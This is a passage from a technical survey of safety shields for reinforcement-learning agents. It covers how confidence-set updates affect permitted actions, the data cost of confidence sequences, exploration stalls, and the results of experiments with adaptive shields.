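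The fallback also tends to be most permissive when there is least data. Before the first update, the adversary can often force a crash whatever the agent does. All the worst-case values are then close to zero, so they are within κ of each other and the shield permits every action. Brorholt and colleagues found that their cautious shields mostly used the fallback until the first update, which helps explain why reward dropped at that update. Nesting the confidence sets would not have prevented this kind of change.

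A weaker guarantee does hold. Once an action in a state meets the threshold, it always will, so the state never returns to the fallback and its permitted set can only grow from then on. Before that, the permitted set can grow or shrink. Anyone checking for growth should therefore record whether each permission comes from the threshold or the fallback.

The shield of Jansen and colleagues has no such turning point, because learning that one action is very safe always makes the others seem riskier by comparison. If the risk of the safest action falls to zero, the shield forbids every action with any risk at all, for any positive δ. Heck and colleagues saw this in all their benchmarks, where some policy could avoid the bad states with certainty. They also tested a version that compares differences in risk instead of ratios. It can permit risky actions even when a perfectly safe one is available,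 but it can still withdraw an action when the safest one's risk falls faster.

Jansen and colleagues also consider a much stricter rule, which assumes that the agent will make the worst possible choices after the present action and compares the resulting risk with a fixed limit. The recursion takes a minimum over actions instead of the usual maximum, but both preserve order, so this shield's permissions do grow under nested sets. They point out that the shield may be too restrictive and may leave some states without any permitted action.

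### Optimistic shields

An optimistic shield judges each action by the most favourable model in the confidence set. Brorholt and colleagues give the example of an action whose risk is estimated to lie between 10 and 30 per cent, when the designer tolerates a risk of up to 20 per cent. A worst-case shield would forbid this action, while an optimistic one would permit it. The researchers tested optimistic shields because a worst-case shield can prevent the agent from exploring.

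Nesting has the opposite effect on an optimistic shield. A maximum over a smaller set is never larger, so the best-case values can only fall with each update and the permitted sets can only shrink. If the interval for the risk narrows from 10–30 per cent to 22–28 per cent, the optimistic shield withdraws the action and never permits it again. An incorrect raw set can therefore make the shield permanently forbid a harmless action.

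A program can compute both shields from the same nested sets. If the true probabilities lie in the intersection, every action that the worst-case shield permits is also permitted under the true probabilities, and every action that the optimistic shield forbids is also forbidden under them. The remaining actions are undecided, and their number never increases. The agent of Brorholt and colleagues, which takes its random steps from the full list of actions, could instead take them only from those that the optimistic shield still permits. This would avoid further tests of actions already known to be too risky.

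If a shield uses a single estimated probability for each transition, as in another of their variants, its permitted set can lose actions as well as gain them, because the estimate can move either way inside a shrinking interval.

### Risk budgets

Under the shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, the agent carries a budget y of remaining risk, which starts at the tolerated risk p for the whole run. Along with each action a, it chooses a budget v(t) for every state t that might come next. The shield sets two conditions. Each v(t) must be at least β(t), the inductive bound on the risk from t, because a smaller budget might be impossible to keep. And even under the least favourable distribution, the expected next budget must not exceed the present one:

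the maximum over P in C(s, a) of Σ P(t) · v(t) is at most y.

If the agent chooses at random among several combinations of action and budgets, the average of these maxima must be at most y.

Suppose the agent has a budget of 0.10 and considers an action that crashes with probability at most 0.04 and otherwise leads to a state t with β(t) = 0.05. A crash uses a budget of 1, so the agent can give t any budget v that is at least β(t) and keeps 0.04 + 0.96 · v at or below 0.10, which means any v from 0.05 to 0.0625. If an update lowers the crash bound to 0.03 and β(t) to 0.04, the range becomes 0.04 to about 0.072, which contains the old one.

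The set of allowed choices for a given state and budget can only grow when the confidence sets are nested and β doesn't rise in any state. Budgets that were at least the old β are also at least the new β. The maximum over the smaller set D(s, a) is no larger than the maximum over C(s, a), and averaging over random choices preserves this inequality. Every old choice therefore still meets both conditions, and every policy that obeyed the old shield obeys the new one. The shield may still forbid an action that the agent took earlier in the same state, but only because the agent has arrived with a smaller budget.

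If the program computes β exactly, nesting ensures that it never rises, by the same induction as before. But the shield accepts any inductive bound, and an approximate one can be looser after an update than before it. If β(t) in the example rose from 0.05 to 0.07 while the crash bound stayed at 0.04, the action would need a budget of at least 0.04 + 0.96 · 0.07 = 0.107, and an agent with 0.10 could no longer take it. An agent already in t with a budget of 0.05 might have no allowed choice.

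The program can prevent this by taking the smaller of the old and new bounds in each state. The result is still a valid bound. Let m(s) be the smaller of β_old(s) and β_new(s), and write B_C and B_D for one application of the risk recursion under the old and the new sets. Because m is nowhere above either bound, and the recursion preserves order,

B_D(m) ≤ B_D(β_new) ≤ β_new, and B_D(m) ≤ B_D(β_old) ≤ B_C(β_old) ≤ β_old.

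So B_D(m) is at most m in every state, which makes m an inductive bound. The proof uses nesting in the step from B_D(β_old) to B_C(β_old), which requires the new sets to lie inside the old ones.

Without nesting, taking the smaller bound can give a false result. Suppose again that two steps in a row each carry a risk of a crash. One update bounds the risks by 0.08 and 0.03, and the next raw set bounds them by 0.02 and 0.10. The smaller bound for the state before the second step is 0.03, which is not valid for the latest raw set because that set allows a risk of 0.10 there. It is valid for the intersection of the two sets, which limits the risks to 0.02 and 0.03.

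With nested sets and a β that never rises, the program can update this shield during a run. If the true probabilities lie in the current set, the expected next budget is at most the present one, regardless of which update produced the set. A violation requires a budget of 1, so as long as every set used during the run contains the true probabilities, the agent can't raise its total risk above p by waiting for updates.

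### Multi-strategies

A set of policies can also grow while a shield that represents only part of it does not. The set of policies whose risk is at most p under every model in the confidence set never shrinks when models are removed. The budget shield can admit all of these policies if β is exact, because the agent declares in advance how it will divide the remaining risk among the possible next states. The impossibility theorem of Heck and colleagues doesn't rule this out, since their shields have access only to the agent's past and present choices of action. A shield that only lists the permitted actions for each state usually has to exclude some safe policies, and it may exclude different ones after each update.

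*Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems (2015)* calls such a list a multi-strategy. Every policy that uses only listed actions must satisfy the specification. A threshold shield instead assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible after the present action. In a multi-strategy, permitting an action in one state increases the possible risk of every path that leads there, and may use up the risk available for actions elsewhere.

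Huynh, Parker and Feng (2025), in *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs*, look for the multi-strategy that permits the most actions. They write the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each state and action, a variable z(s, a) is 1 if the multi-strategy permits the action and 0 otherwise. For a safety specification, each state has a risk bound r(s), which is 1 in unsafe states and at most p in the initial state. The bound must also be at least Σ P(t) · r(t) for every permitted action and every distribution P in C(s, a). The program maximises the sum of all z(s, a).

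A shield can permit more actions when its probability intervals are narrower. In the paper's example, a robot has to reach a goal with probability at least 0.65, either by one fast action or by two slower and safer ones. The shield permits only the fast action when every probability is uncertain by 0.1, but it permits both options when the uncertainty is 0.05.

If the confidence sets are nested, the old multi-strategy also remains a valid solution after every update, because its constraints must hold for fewer distributions. The number of permitted actions therefore never falls, but the new optimum may permit different actions. Suppose an agent enters one of two rooms, each with probability 0.5, and the tolerated risk is 0.10. Both rooms have a safe exit. The first also has a shortcut A, and the second has shortcuts B and C, which share a crash bound.

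| Update | Crash bound for A | Crash bound for B and C | Risk with A | Risk with B and C | Risk with all three | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.23 | A |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.17 | B and C |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.055 | 0.095 | all three |

At the second update, the program can permit either A or both B and C. It maximizes the number of permitted actions, so it withdraws A even though the bound for A has not changed. Combining the old and new lists would be unsafe, because an agent could then take a shortcut in whichever room it enters, with a risk of up to 0.17. Each list on its own keeps the risk below 0.10. A list can also change without new data because, as Huynh and colleagues note, several multi-strategies may tie for the most permitted actions, and the solver may return any of them.

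The remedy is to add the constraint z(s, a) = 1 for every action that the previous multi-strategy permitted. The old solution satisfies this constraint, so the problem always has a solution and the permitted sets grow. In the example, the program keeps A at the second update instead of switching to B and C, so it permits one action fewer than it could. At the third update it permits all three. The constraint also removes variables from a calculation that can be slow. On a vehicle-navigation model with 567 states, the faster of the two formulations that Huynh and colleagues tested took about 43 minutes, which is a long time if the program has to run at every update.

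A softer version weights actions differently in the objective, an option Huynh and colleagues mention. If A has weight 1.5 and the other shortcuts have weight 1, the program still switches to B and C at the second update, because their combined weight is 2. With weight 2.5, A stays permitted. If each earlier permission weighs more than all possible new ones together, the program never withdraws an earlier permission.

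Heck and colleagues extend their shields in a similar way, but add one choice at a time. They keep each addition only if the resulting shield is still safe, so no permitted choice is lost. The outcome depends on the order of additions, and they warn that adding less useful choices early can block more useful ones later. The inclusion constraint has the same weakness, since it keeps whatever was permitted on the basis of early data.

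Heck and colleagues prove that extending the shield at every step of a run can allow unsafe policies, even if every individual shield is safe. Suppose the program uses the bounds from the second update and the shield starts with only the safe exits. If the agent enters the first room, the program checks A, finds a total risk of 0.08 and permits it. If the agent enters the second room instead, the program permits B and C, with a total risk of 0.09. The agent can then take a shortcut in whichever room it enters, for a risk of up to 0.17, because the program checked each room's shortcuts on the assumption that the agent would use the safe exit in the other room. Heck and colleagues' online method avoids this by blocking a new choice the first time the agent proposes it. If the choice passes the check, the shield permits it from the next episode on.

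## What simultaneous coverage costs in data

The permissions of a threshold shield on nested sets are justified as long as the running intersection contains the true probabilities T, which happens exactly when every raw set so far contains T. The running intersection therefore has the same simultaneous coverage as the raw sets, for example 95 per cent, and computing it takes no extra data. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2021) make the same point in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* and credit it to Darling and Robbins (1967).

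The extra data is needed to give the raw sets simultaneous coverage, before any intersection. Hoeffding's interval has only pointwise coverage. The interval after 500 visits is wrong with probability at most 0.05, and so is the one after 800, but the chance that at least one of them is wrong can be higher. A designer who wants every shield used in training to be sound needs simultaneous coverage even without intersecting the sets, because a single bad set can let the agent take a dangerous action until the next update. Brorholt and colleagues split δ over transitions but not over updates, so even with an interval method that has a guarantee, the guarantee covers each of their shields separately, not the whole series.

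### How pointwise coverage wears out

Over a few updates the loss is modest. In the crash example, each of the three intervals misses the true value with probability at most 0.05, so the chance that any of them misses it is at most 0.15, and their intersection has a confidence of at least 85 per cent. This sum of error probabilities, called a union bound, holds however the errors are related, but it tends to be pessimistic because intervals computed from overlapping data are often wrong together. If exact 95 per cent intervals for normally distributed data are recomputed from all the data after each equal batch, the chance that at least one misses the true value is about 19 per cent after ten updates and 37 per cent after a hundred. If each interval used only its own batch, the figures would be 40 and 99 per cent.

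The chance of a miss keeps rising towards one. Write σ for the standard deviation of a single observation, which is sqrt(p(1 − p)) for a crash with probability p. After n visits, the estimate typically misses p by about σ/√n, the standard error. According to the law of the iterated logarithm, the error also returns infinitely often, with probability one, to almost

σ · sqrt(2 · ln ln n / n).

A pointwise interval shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but the error in the observed frequency repeatedly reaches the order of √(ln ln n / n). Because ln ln n grows without limit, though extremely slowly, the error eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of 1/√n, and the interval misses the true value. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) proves this for pointwise methods whose intervals contain the observed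 frequency and shrink at the usual rate, which include Hoeffding and Clopper–Pearson. The proof uses a true probability of 1/2, but the argument works for any value strictly between 0 and 1. A program that keeps intersecting such intervals will therefore, with probability one, eventually exclude T, and later updates cannot restore it.

This may take a very long time. For a fair coin and Hoeffding's interval with δ = 0.05, the expression above reaches the edge of the interval only after about 2 × 10¹⁷ tosses, when ln n = 40. The interval can miss the true value at a single toss count much sooner, but such misses are rare because Hoeffding's interval is so wide. In the crash example, where p = 0.04, the upper bound can't fall below the true value in the first thousand visits, because the radius alone is larger than 0.04.

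Kueffner and colleagues likewise couldn't find a case in which existing programs using Hoeffding's bound reliably fail. They still consider the correctness proofs in six earlier papers, including the one by Suilen and colleagues, invalid because those papers use the full δ at every update. In practice, the slack in Hoeffding's inequality protects such programs. A designer who replaces it with a tighter interval to save data loses that protection.

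### Sharing δ among the updates

If the program will perform K updates, it can compute each raw set with error probability δ/K. By the union bound, all K sets are then correct together with probability at least 1 − δ. In Hoeffding's radius, this replaces ln(2/δ) with ln(2K/δ). For the crash example with K = 3, the bounds become:

| Visits | Estimate | Upper bound, pointwise | Upper bound, K = 3 | Running intersection, K = 3 | Action, K = 3 |
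|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.030 | 0.098 | 0.107 | 0.107 | forbidden |
| 500 | 0.040 | 0.101 | 0.109 | 0.107 | forbidden |
| 800 | 0.040 | 0.088 | 0.095 | 0.095 | permitted |

The shield now permits the action only after 800 visits, because the wider interval no longer lets the lucky estimate at 400 through.

The number of visits required grows only logarithmically with K, the number of updates. If the estimate stays at 0.04, the shield permits the action once the radius is at most 0.06, which takes ln(2K/δ)/(2 · 0.06²) visits. That is 513 visits with pointwise coverage, 833 for K = 10, 1,152 for K = 100 and 1,472 for K = 1,000. Each tenfold increase in K adds about 320 visits.

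Allowing for repeated updates widens the interval proportionally less in a large model, because the program has already split δ over many transitions. Planning for 100 updates makes the interval 50 per cent wider with one transition, but only 20 per cent wider with 1,000. In the larger model, the number of visits needed rises from 1,472 to 2,112.

The designer has to choose K in advance. If training runs longer than planned, the program can stop recomputing the sets and keep the last intersection, which remains valid, but the shield then stops improving. To keep updating the sets indefinitely, the program can give update i a share δᵢ, with the shares adding up to at most δ. One choice is δᵢ = 6δ/(π²i²), which gives the first update 61 per cent of δ and the hundredth 0.006 per cent. Permitting the action at the hundredth update then takes 1,861 visits, compared with 1,152 if the designer had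 planned for exactly 100 updates.

Halving the share at each update, so that δᵢ = δ/2ⁱ, works badly when updates are evenly spaced. Kueffner and colleagues prove that the width of the confidence intervals then doesn't shrink to zero. If each update adds 80 visits, for example, the radius levels off at about 0.066, so the shield never permits an action with an estimated crash probability of 0.04. Halving does work if the gaps between updates also double.

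Doubling the gaps between updates is a good idea anyway. The program recomputes the interval for a state-action pair only when the pair's visit count has doubled. It can still recompute the shield every 1,000 episodes, using the latest interval for each pair. Wang's algorithm retains its regions on the same schedule. With shares proportional to 1/i², the extra data needed for simultaneous coverage grows with ln ln n, the slowest growth possible under the law of the iterated logarithm.

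The drawback is the wait between recomputations. If the radius is recomputed at 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 visits, it is still slightly too large at 800 to permit the action. With the share of the error probability set aside for the fifth recomputation, 1,029 visits would be enough, but that recomputation happens only at 1,600.

Counting visits separately for each state-action pair also avoids wasting part of δ. When the program splits δ over global updates, it uses some of δ on every pair at every update, even if the agent hasn't visited that pair since the last one. Kueffner and colleagues therefore divide δ among the pairs first and then spread each pair's share over that pair's own visits.

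### Visit counts that depend on the outcomes

Dividing δ among the updates isn't quite enough for a learning agent, because Hoeffding's inequality assumes that the number of visits was fixed beforehand. Updating every 1,000 episodes fixes the number of episodes, but the number of visits to an action still depends on earlier outcomes, since the agent returns to actions that went well and abandons those that didn't.

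Suppose an agent tries an action until it first crashes and then never tries it again. Its final estimate of the crash probability is one divided by the number of tries. If the true probability is 0.04, this estimate is 0.134 on average, more than three times the true value.

That error is on the safe side, but errors in the other direction occur when testing stops after good results. For example, a shield with θ = 0.10 should forbid an action whose crash probability is just above 0.10. The program computes a 95 per cent Clopper–Pearson interval for this probability after 100 visits. If the interval's upper end is below 0.10, the shield permits the action and testing ends. Otherwise, the agent makes another 100 visits and the program recomputes the interval from all 200.

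The first interval is too low if there were at most four crashes, which has a probability of 2.4 per cent. The second is too low if there were at most eleven, with a probability of 1.7 per cent. Both probabilities are within the 2.5 per cent that the method allows on each side. But the program's final interval is too low in 3.4 per cent of cases, because the agent makes the second hundred visits only if the first interval isn't too low.

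The outcomes for each state-action pair can be treated as a list written in advance, with the nth visit revealing the nth entry. Since the transition probabilities depend only on the state and the action, the entries are independent draws, regardless of why the agent returned. The problem can therefore be repaired with a bound that holds for the first n entries for all n at once, because it then holds for however many entries the agent has revealed at any moment. Wang and Ramdas (2023), in *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation*, describe the difference between a pointwise guarantee and this stronger one as a change in the order of two conditions. The pointwise guarantee is that for every n, the interval is correct with probability 0.95, whereas the stronger guarantee is that with probability 0.95, the interval is correct for every n.

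If the visit counts may depend on the outcomes in any way, the intervals must be valid for all n at once. Howard and colleagues prove that this is necessary for intervals to stay valid under every stopping rule. One such rule stops at the first interval that misses the true value, so it ends on a miss whenever one occurs.

Recomputing at doubled visit counts meets the requirement, because the counts are fixed in advance and only the time the agent reaches them is random. The program could also apply Hoeffding's inequality at every count, with shares proportional to 1/n². Permission would then take 2,785 visits. The number is this high because the union bound adds up the failure probabilities at neighbouring counts, even though those counts share almost all their data.

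### Betting against candidate values

A confidence sequence is a sequence of confidence sets with simultaneous coverage over all sample sizes. Many of the tighter ones rely on an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939. Suppose a gambler starts with one unit, can't go into debt, and plays only games that are fair or unfavourable. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. If the probability were higher, the gambler could stop on reaching 1/δ and would have more than one unit on average, which is impossible in such games.

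To test a candidate value q for the crash probability, the gambler bets on each outcome at odds that would be fair if q were true. Before each visit, the gambler predicts the probability of a crash from the earlier visits. A crash multiplies the wealth by the predicted crash probability divided by q, and a safe outcome multiplies it by the predicted probability of safety divided by 1 − q. If q is the true value, the average multiplier is one, so the probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 0.05. If q is false, the wealth grows exponentially in the long run, provided the predictions approach the true probability. The confidence set contains every q for which the wealth is still below 20.

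For one simple way of predicting, the wealth has an explicit formula. After n visits with m crashes, let the predicted probability of a crash on the next visit be (m + 1)/(n + 2). The wealth is then

1 / ((n + 1) · B(m; n, q)),

where B(m; n, q) is the binomial probability of exactly m crashes in n visits when each has probability q. Kueffner and colleagues call this the Beta test. In the crash example, the shield permits the action once the test has excluded q = 0.10. After 250 visits with 10 crashes, the wealth against this value is about 17. After 275 visits with 11 crashes, it is about 31, so the action becomes permitted.

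Ville's inequality limits the chance that the wealth against the true value *ever* reaches 20. The program can therefore discard a value permanently the first time the wealth against it reaches 20, and it does this by taking the running intersection of the sets. The latest set alone would readmit a value if the wealth against it later fell below 20.

Howard and colleagues apply Ville's inequality under much broader assumptions, including those of Hoeffding's inequality. In a mixture bound, the gambler divides the initial stake among bets of many sizes. If a normal distribution determines the division, the radius for a crash probability is

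r = (1/n) · sqrt((n/4 + ρ) · ln((n/4 + ρ)/(δ²ρ))).

The designer chooses the number ρ, which determines the visit count at which the bound is tightest relative to the standard error. With the best choice for this example, permission takes 640 visits, 25 per cent more than the 513 for pointwise coverage. Guessing the visit count wrongly costs little. For δ = 0.05, the radius is about 3.0 standard errors at the count for which ρ was chosen and about 3.6 at a hundred times that count. (These are standard errors for p = 1/2, the largest possible.)

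A stitched bound divides time into periods, each longer than the last by a constant factor. It uses a separate bound for each period, shares δ among the periods, and joins the pieces into a smooth curve. For a crash probability, the simplest version has the radius

r = 0.85 · sqrt((ln ln(2n) + 0.72 · ln(10.4/δ)) / n),

and permission takes 1,183 visits. In the very long run the stitched bound is narrower, since it grows with ln ln n where the mixture grows with ln n. In the comparison of Howard and colleagues, however, the mixture is narrower over about three orders of magnitude, and they advise against stitching unless a simple formula is vital.

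They also compare confidence sequences with the usual fixed-sample interval based on the normal approximation. One of their numerically computed bounds stays at most twice as wide as that interval over five orders of magnitude in time. Since halving a radius takes four times as many visits, this comparison suggests that simultaneous coverage over all counts needs at most about four times as much data.

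### The bill for one action

The table compares the visits needed to permit the action when the estimate stays at 0.04 and θ = 0.10. In the last column, the program splits δ = 0.05 over 1,000 transitions.

| Bound | Valid at | Visits, one transition | Visits, 1,000 transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | one fixed count | 513 | 1,472 |
| Hoeffding, δ/100 | 100 fixed counts | 1,152 | 2,112 |
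| Hoeffding, shares of 1/n² | every count | 2,785 | 3,833 |
| Stitched | every count | 1,183 | 2,197 |
| Normal mixture, best ρ | every count | 640 | 1,666 |
| Clopper–Pearson | one fixed count | 100 | 350 |
| Clopper–Pearson, δ/100 | 100 fixed counts | 275 | 525 |
| Beta test | every count | 275 | 550 |

(The last three rows move in steps of 25, because an estimate of exactly 0.04 requires a whole number of crashes.)

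The choice of interval affects the number of visits needed here more than the step from pointwise to simultaneous coverage does. The Beta test holds at every count, yet it needs about half as many visits as a pointwise Hoeffding interval. A designer who already uses Hoeffding's inequality could therefore switch to the Beta test and get simultaneous coverage with less data. Compared with pointwise Clopper–Pearson, simultaneous coverage raises the requirement from 100 visits to 275.

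The saving is this large because crashes are rare, while Hoeffding's inequality uses the variance of an outcome with probability 1/2, whatever the actual probability. In simulations by Howard and colleagues, a confidence sequence built on Hoeffding's assumptions did well for outcomes with probability 0.5 but was far too wide for outcomes with probability 0.01. A shield mostly has to bound the probabilities of rare events, so it should use a method that accounts for their lower variance.

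With the data from the three updates in the crash example, the Beta test gives upper bounds of 0.073, 0.081 and 0.072. All are below 0.10, so the action stays permitted throughout. But the unlucky hundred visits raise the bound from 0.073 to 0.081, and a rise like this could end the permission of an action closer to the threshold. The running intersection keeps the bound at 0.073 at that update.

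A simple alternative is to compute the Clopper–Pearson interval only at 100, 200, 400 visits and so on, halving the share of δ each time. The program then permits the action at 200 visits. With 1,000 transitions it needs 800 visits, compared with 550 for the Beta test, because the interval at 400 just misses the threshold and the next one is computed at 800.

Another option is an empirical Bernstein bound, which estimates the variance from the data. Howard and colleagues give an explicit version that would permit the action after about 600 visits. Its large constant terms matter less as data accumulate, so it compares better at higher counts. *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices* (2025) derives a new bound of this kind, which also needs no numerical search. The Beta test is the more natural choice for crashes, which either happen or don't, because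 it uses exact binomial probabilities.

Kueffner and colleagues measured the differences on a set of benchmark MDPs, where the task was to estimate the highest achievable probability of reaching a goal. For each method, they took the ratio of the samples it needed to the samples the best method needed on the same model, and averaged this ratio across models. The average was 1.5 for the Beta test, 1.6 for Clopper–Pearson at widening gaps, and 3.3 for Hoeffding's inequality at every count. It was 50 for the only earlier method they knew to be sound, by Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019).

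Better statistics explain only part of that last gap, because the new programs also refine their value estimates during sampling and use those estimates to choose where to sample next. The comparison between 1.5 and 3.3 is more relevant to a shield because both methods ran in the same program. It suggests that replacing Hoeffding's inequality reduces the data needed by about half. However, that agent could explore unsafe states, so the figures don't show how fast an agent restricted by a shield would collect its data.

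### Actions with many successors

For an action with several successors, the program can run a Beta test on each one and divide the action's share of δ among them. The intervals form a box, so the running intersection works as before. Kueffner and colleagues also describe a betting test for whole distributions, which makes this division unnecessary. Using the resulting set directly in the safety calculation gave the best score in their experiments, 1.3. On single distributions, the set was sometimes more precise than pointwise Clopper–Pearson intervals that use all of δ at one sample size.

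As with Kullback–Leibler balls, the worst case in one such set is easy to find, but intersections of these sets are awkward to work with, so the program should again enclose each set in a box. It can find the sides of the box with the same worst-case search by giving one successor value 1 and all the others value 0. The smallest achievable sum is then the lower bound on that successor's probability, and the largest is the upper bound.

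*On the Tightness and Computational Tractability of Higher-Dimensional Confidence Sequences* (2026) takes a similar approach to data with several measurements per observation. It starts from a tight confidence sequence. Checking whether a single vector belongs to the set after t observations in D dimensions takes computation that grows like t to the power D. The paper encloses this set in a box, an ellipsoid or the intersection of the two, which takes computation that grows only linearly with the dimension. A shield that uses the box loses part of the gain from testing whole distributions.

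### How much the intersection narrows the sets

Howard and colleagues note that the running intersection is never larger than the latest set and "may be much smaller", but they don't measure the difference. Kueffner and colleagues suggest intersecting all earlier intervals when a program recomputes the interval only at selected counts, and they don't measure the difference either.

A rough calculation for pooled data suggests that old intervals seldom tighten the current one. The calculation uses the normal mixture, with ρ chosen for the current visit count. When the agent had made half as many visits, the radius was about 43 per cent larger. For an outcome with probability 1/2, the old upper bound is therefore lower than the new one only if the old estimate was lower by more than 1.3 current standard errors, which happens about 9 per cent of the time. For a crash probability of 0.04, the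 same bound is much wider relative to the actual fluctuations, and the old upper bound is lower less than 0.1 per cent of the time.

More recent intervals tighten the current one more often, but usually by less, because their radii are closer to the current radius. When a program pools its data, intersecting the intervals should therefore narrow the sets only slightly.

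## Whether the permitted set grows in practice

Nesting the confidence sets keeps the permitted set from shrinking but doesn't guarantee that it grows. If the confidence sets are all identical, for example, they are still nested, but the shield never changes. Growth requires new data, mostly about actions that the shield still forbids, and a cautious shield keeps the agent from collecting those data.

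### How exploration stalls

Suppose an action might cause a crash and the agent has never tried it. The interval for the crash probability is [0, 1], so the worst-case safety value is 0 and the shield forbids the action. An agent that obeys the shield never takes the action, so at the next update the visit count is still zero, the raw interval is again [0, 1], and intersecting it with the old interval changes nothing. The action can stay forbidden forever, even if it is perfectly safe. Brorholt and colleagues report that learning under a cautious shield can fail in practice for this reason.

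The stall can also block actions whose own risk is well known. Suppose going through a door never causes a crash, but every action in the room behind it is untried and might cause one. The room has a worst-case value of 0, so going through the door does too, and the shield keeps the agent out of the only place it could collect the missing data.

Some actions can become permitted without being tried. If the graph is known and every possible successor of an action has a worst-case value of at least 0.9, the action's value is also at least 0.9, whatever the transition probabilities are. Better data about the successors can therefore be enough to permit the action. The stall affects actions with at least one dangerous successor.

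A milder stall occurs among permitted actions, because a reward-seeking agent stops choosing those with low reward. Their intervals then stop narrowing, and can even widen if each update gets a smaller share of δ than the last. For example, with shares proportional to 1/i², as in the previous section, an action with 2,000 visits and an estimated crash probability of 0.04 has an upper bound of 0.087 at the tenth update. If the agent never chooses the action again, the bound passes 0.10 at update 166, and a shield with θ = 0.10 that uses only the latest raw set withdraws the action without any new observation of it. The running intersection keeps the bound at 0.087.

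The designer can reward the agent for visiting such actions again. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) adds to the reward a bonus that grows with the model's uncertainty about the outcome, so the agent also collects data where it expects little reward. This helps with permitted actions that the agent would otherwise not visit, but it can help with forbidden actions only through what they have in common with permitted ones.

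### Random steps outside the shield

Brorholt and colleagues' agent chooses 5 per cent of its actions at random from the full list. In any state it keeps visiting, every action therefore gets data eventually, which lets the agent escape the stall there.

No threshold limits the risk from the random steps. With four actions per state, the agent takes any particular forbidden action by chance on 1.25 per cent of its steps. If it passes ten times per episode through states where one forbidden action causes a crash half the time, these random steps alone cause a crash in about 6 per cent of episodes, which is more than the 5 per cent that the shield tolerates by default.

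How far one random step takes the agent depends on the fallback. Suppose the agent must take three forbidden actions in a row to cross an unexplored stretch. If the fallback is to brake, all three must come from random steps, which happens about once in 512,000 (80³) attempts. Under the fallback of Brorholt and colleagues, one random step may be enough. Beyond that step, every action is untried, so the fallback permits them all, and the agent explores quickly but without protection.

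A risk budget allows a more controlled kind of experiment. The shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues permits random choices between actions as long as the average worst-case risk stays within the budget. Suppose an agent with a budget of 0.10 has one action with a worst-case risk of 0.02 and an untried one with a worst-case risk of 1. It may choose the untried action with probability q if

q · 1 + (1 − q) · 0.02 ≤ 0.10,

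which allows q up to about 0.08. Collecting 400 visits would take about 4,900 runs, none of which carries a total risk above 0.10, even if the action always crashes. The method needs some budget to spare, however. If the safest action already uses all of it, q is zero and the stall returns. A threshold shield, which rules on each action separately, can't offer this choice at all. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues do not test it as a way to explore, because their data come from a simulator.

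### Optimism about safety and about reward

An optimistic shield permits an untried action until the data show that it is too risky, so it doesn't stall, but the agent has to crash to produce that evidence. With a tolerance of θ = 0.10, δ = 0.05 and a true crash probability of 0.20, the lower end of Hoeffding's interval typically passes 0.10 only after 185 visits, 37 of them crashes. The lower end of the Clopper–Pearson interval passes it after about 50 visits, ten of them crashes. Forbidding an action takes more crashes the closer its risk is to the tolerance.

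Brorholt and colleagues suggest starting with an optimistic shield and gradually raising the safety threshold so that the final shield is stricter. This may well be a good way to learn, but each increase can withdraw permitted actions, which nesting is meant to prevent.

Optimism can also apply to the reward alone. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) describes an algorithm that chooses only among policies that are safe under a pessimistic estimate, but estimates their reward optimistically. With high probability it never violates the safety constraint, and its total loss of reward over K episodes, compared with the best safe policy, grows roughly like √K. The average loss per episode therefore tends to zero, which would be impossible if exploration stalled permanently. The constraint here limits an expected cost over the whole episode,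 which allows the same kind of mixing as a risk budget.

### An adaptive shield in five environments

The experiments of Brorholt and colleagues are the most direct evidence on how a shield develops when the agent collects its own data. They tested 21 configurations and repeated each run 100 times. In the aircraft environment (1,665 states), the agent must keep its distance from a passing plane that changes altitude at random. In sinkholes (400 states), several goals of different value lie among holes, and in crossroads (202 states), the agent chooses between a safe road and a risky one with a higher reward. Antlion has 400 states and gravity has 2,000. For comparison, they trained an agent without a shield, which received a penalty for each violation, and one with an "oracle" shield computed from the true probabilities.

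In most environments, the adaptive shield led to about as many violations during training as the oracle shield did. The agent without a shield was generally less safe despite the penalty, especially in crossroads and gravity.

Other results suggest that the permitted set grows. After one or two updates, some action met the threshold most of the time in every environment except aircraft, so the cautious shield no longer relied mainly on its fallback. With Hoeffding intervals, however, the cautious shield sometimes stayed on the fallback. These fallback rates also cover only the states that the agent visits. An agent that keeps to one narrow, well-known route will rarely need the fallback, even if most of the state space remains closed. This seems to have happened in antlion, where maps of visited states show that agents with cautious interval shields reached the goal along a few narrow paths,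 while agents with the oracle shield or no shield roamed more widely. The learned model's average error also supports this explanation. It fell most at the first update and changed little afterwards, because later data came mainly from transitions that the agent already knew.

The agent with a shield built on point estimates hardly left the area around the start. The shield's prior may explain this. For an action with two possible successors, the prior treats each as if it had already been observed nine times. If one successor is a crash, the estimated risk starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.05 only after the action has been tried 162 times without a crash. The permitted set can therefore fail to grow even when the shield doesn't use intervals.

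The drop in reward at the first update, when the threshold replaces the permissive fallback, came in antlion, sinkholes and gravity. How long the program waits before that update made a large difference. For each number of episodes between updates, the table gives the mean reward of the final policy and the probability that it produces an unsafe episode. (In crossroads, both stayed the same, at 5.12 and 0.0%.)

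| Environment | 250 episodes | 500 episodes | 1,000 episodes (default) | 1,500 episodes | 2,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 14.94, 12.9% | 14.99, 10.5% | 14.89, 8.3% | 14.81, 7.8% | 14.72, 7.0% |
| Antlion | −10.74, 9.7% | −10.46, 11.0% | 5.27, 4.5% | 6.17, 3.7% | 6.06, 4.0% |
| Sinkholes | 78.71, 5.4% | 84.78, 4.1% | 57.05, 3.6% | 54.40, 3.6% | 57.93, 3.6% |
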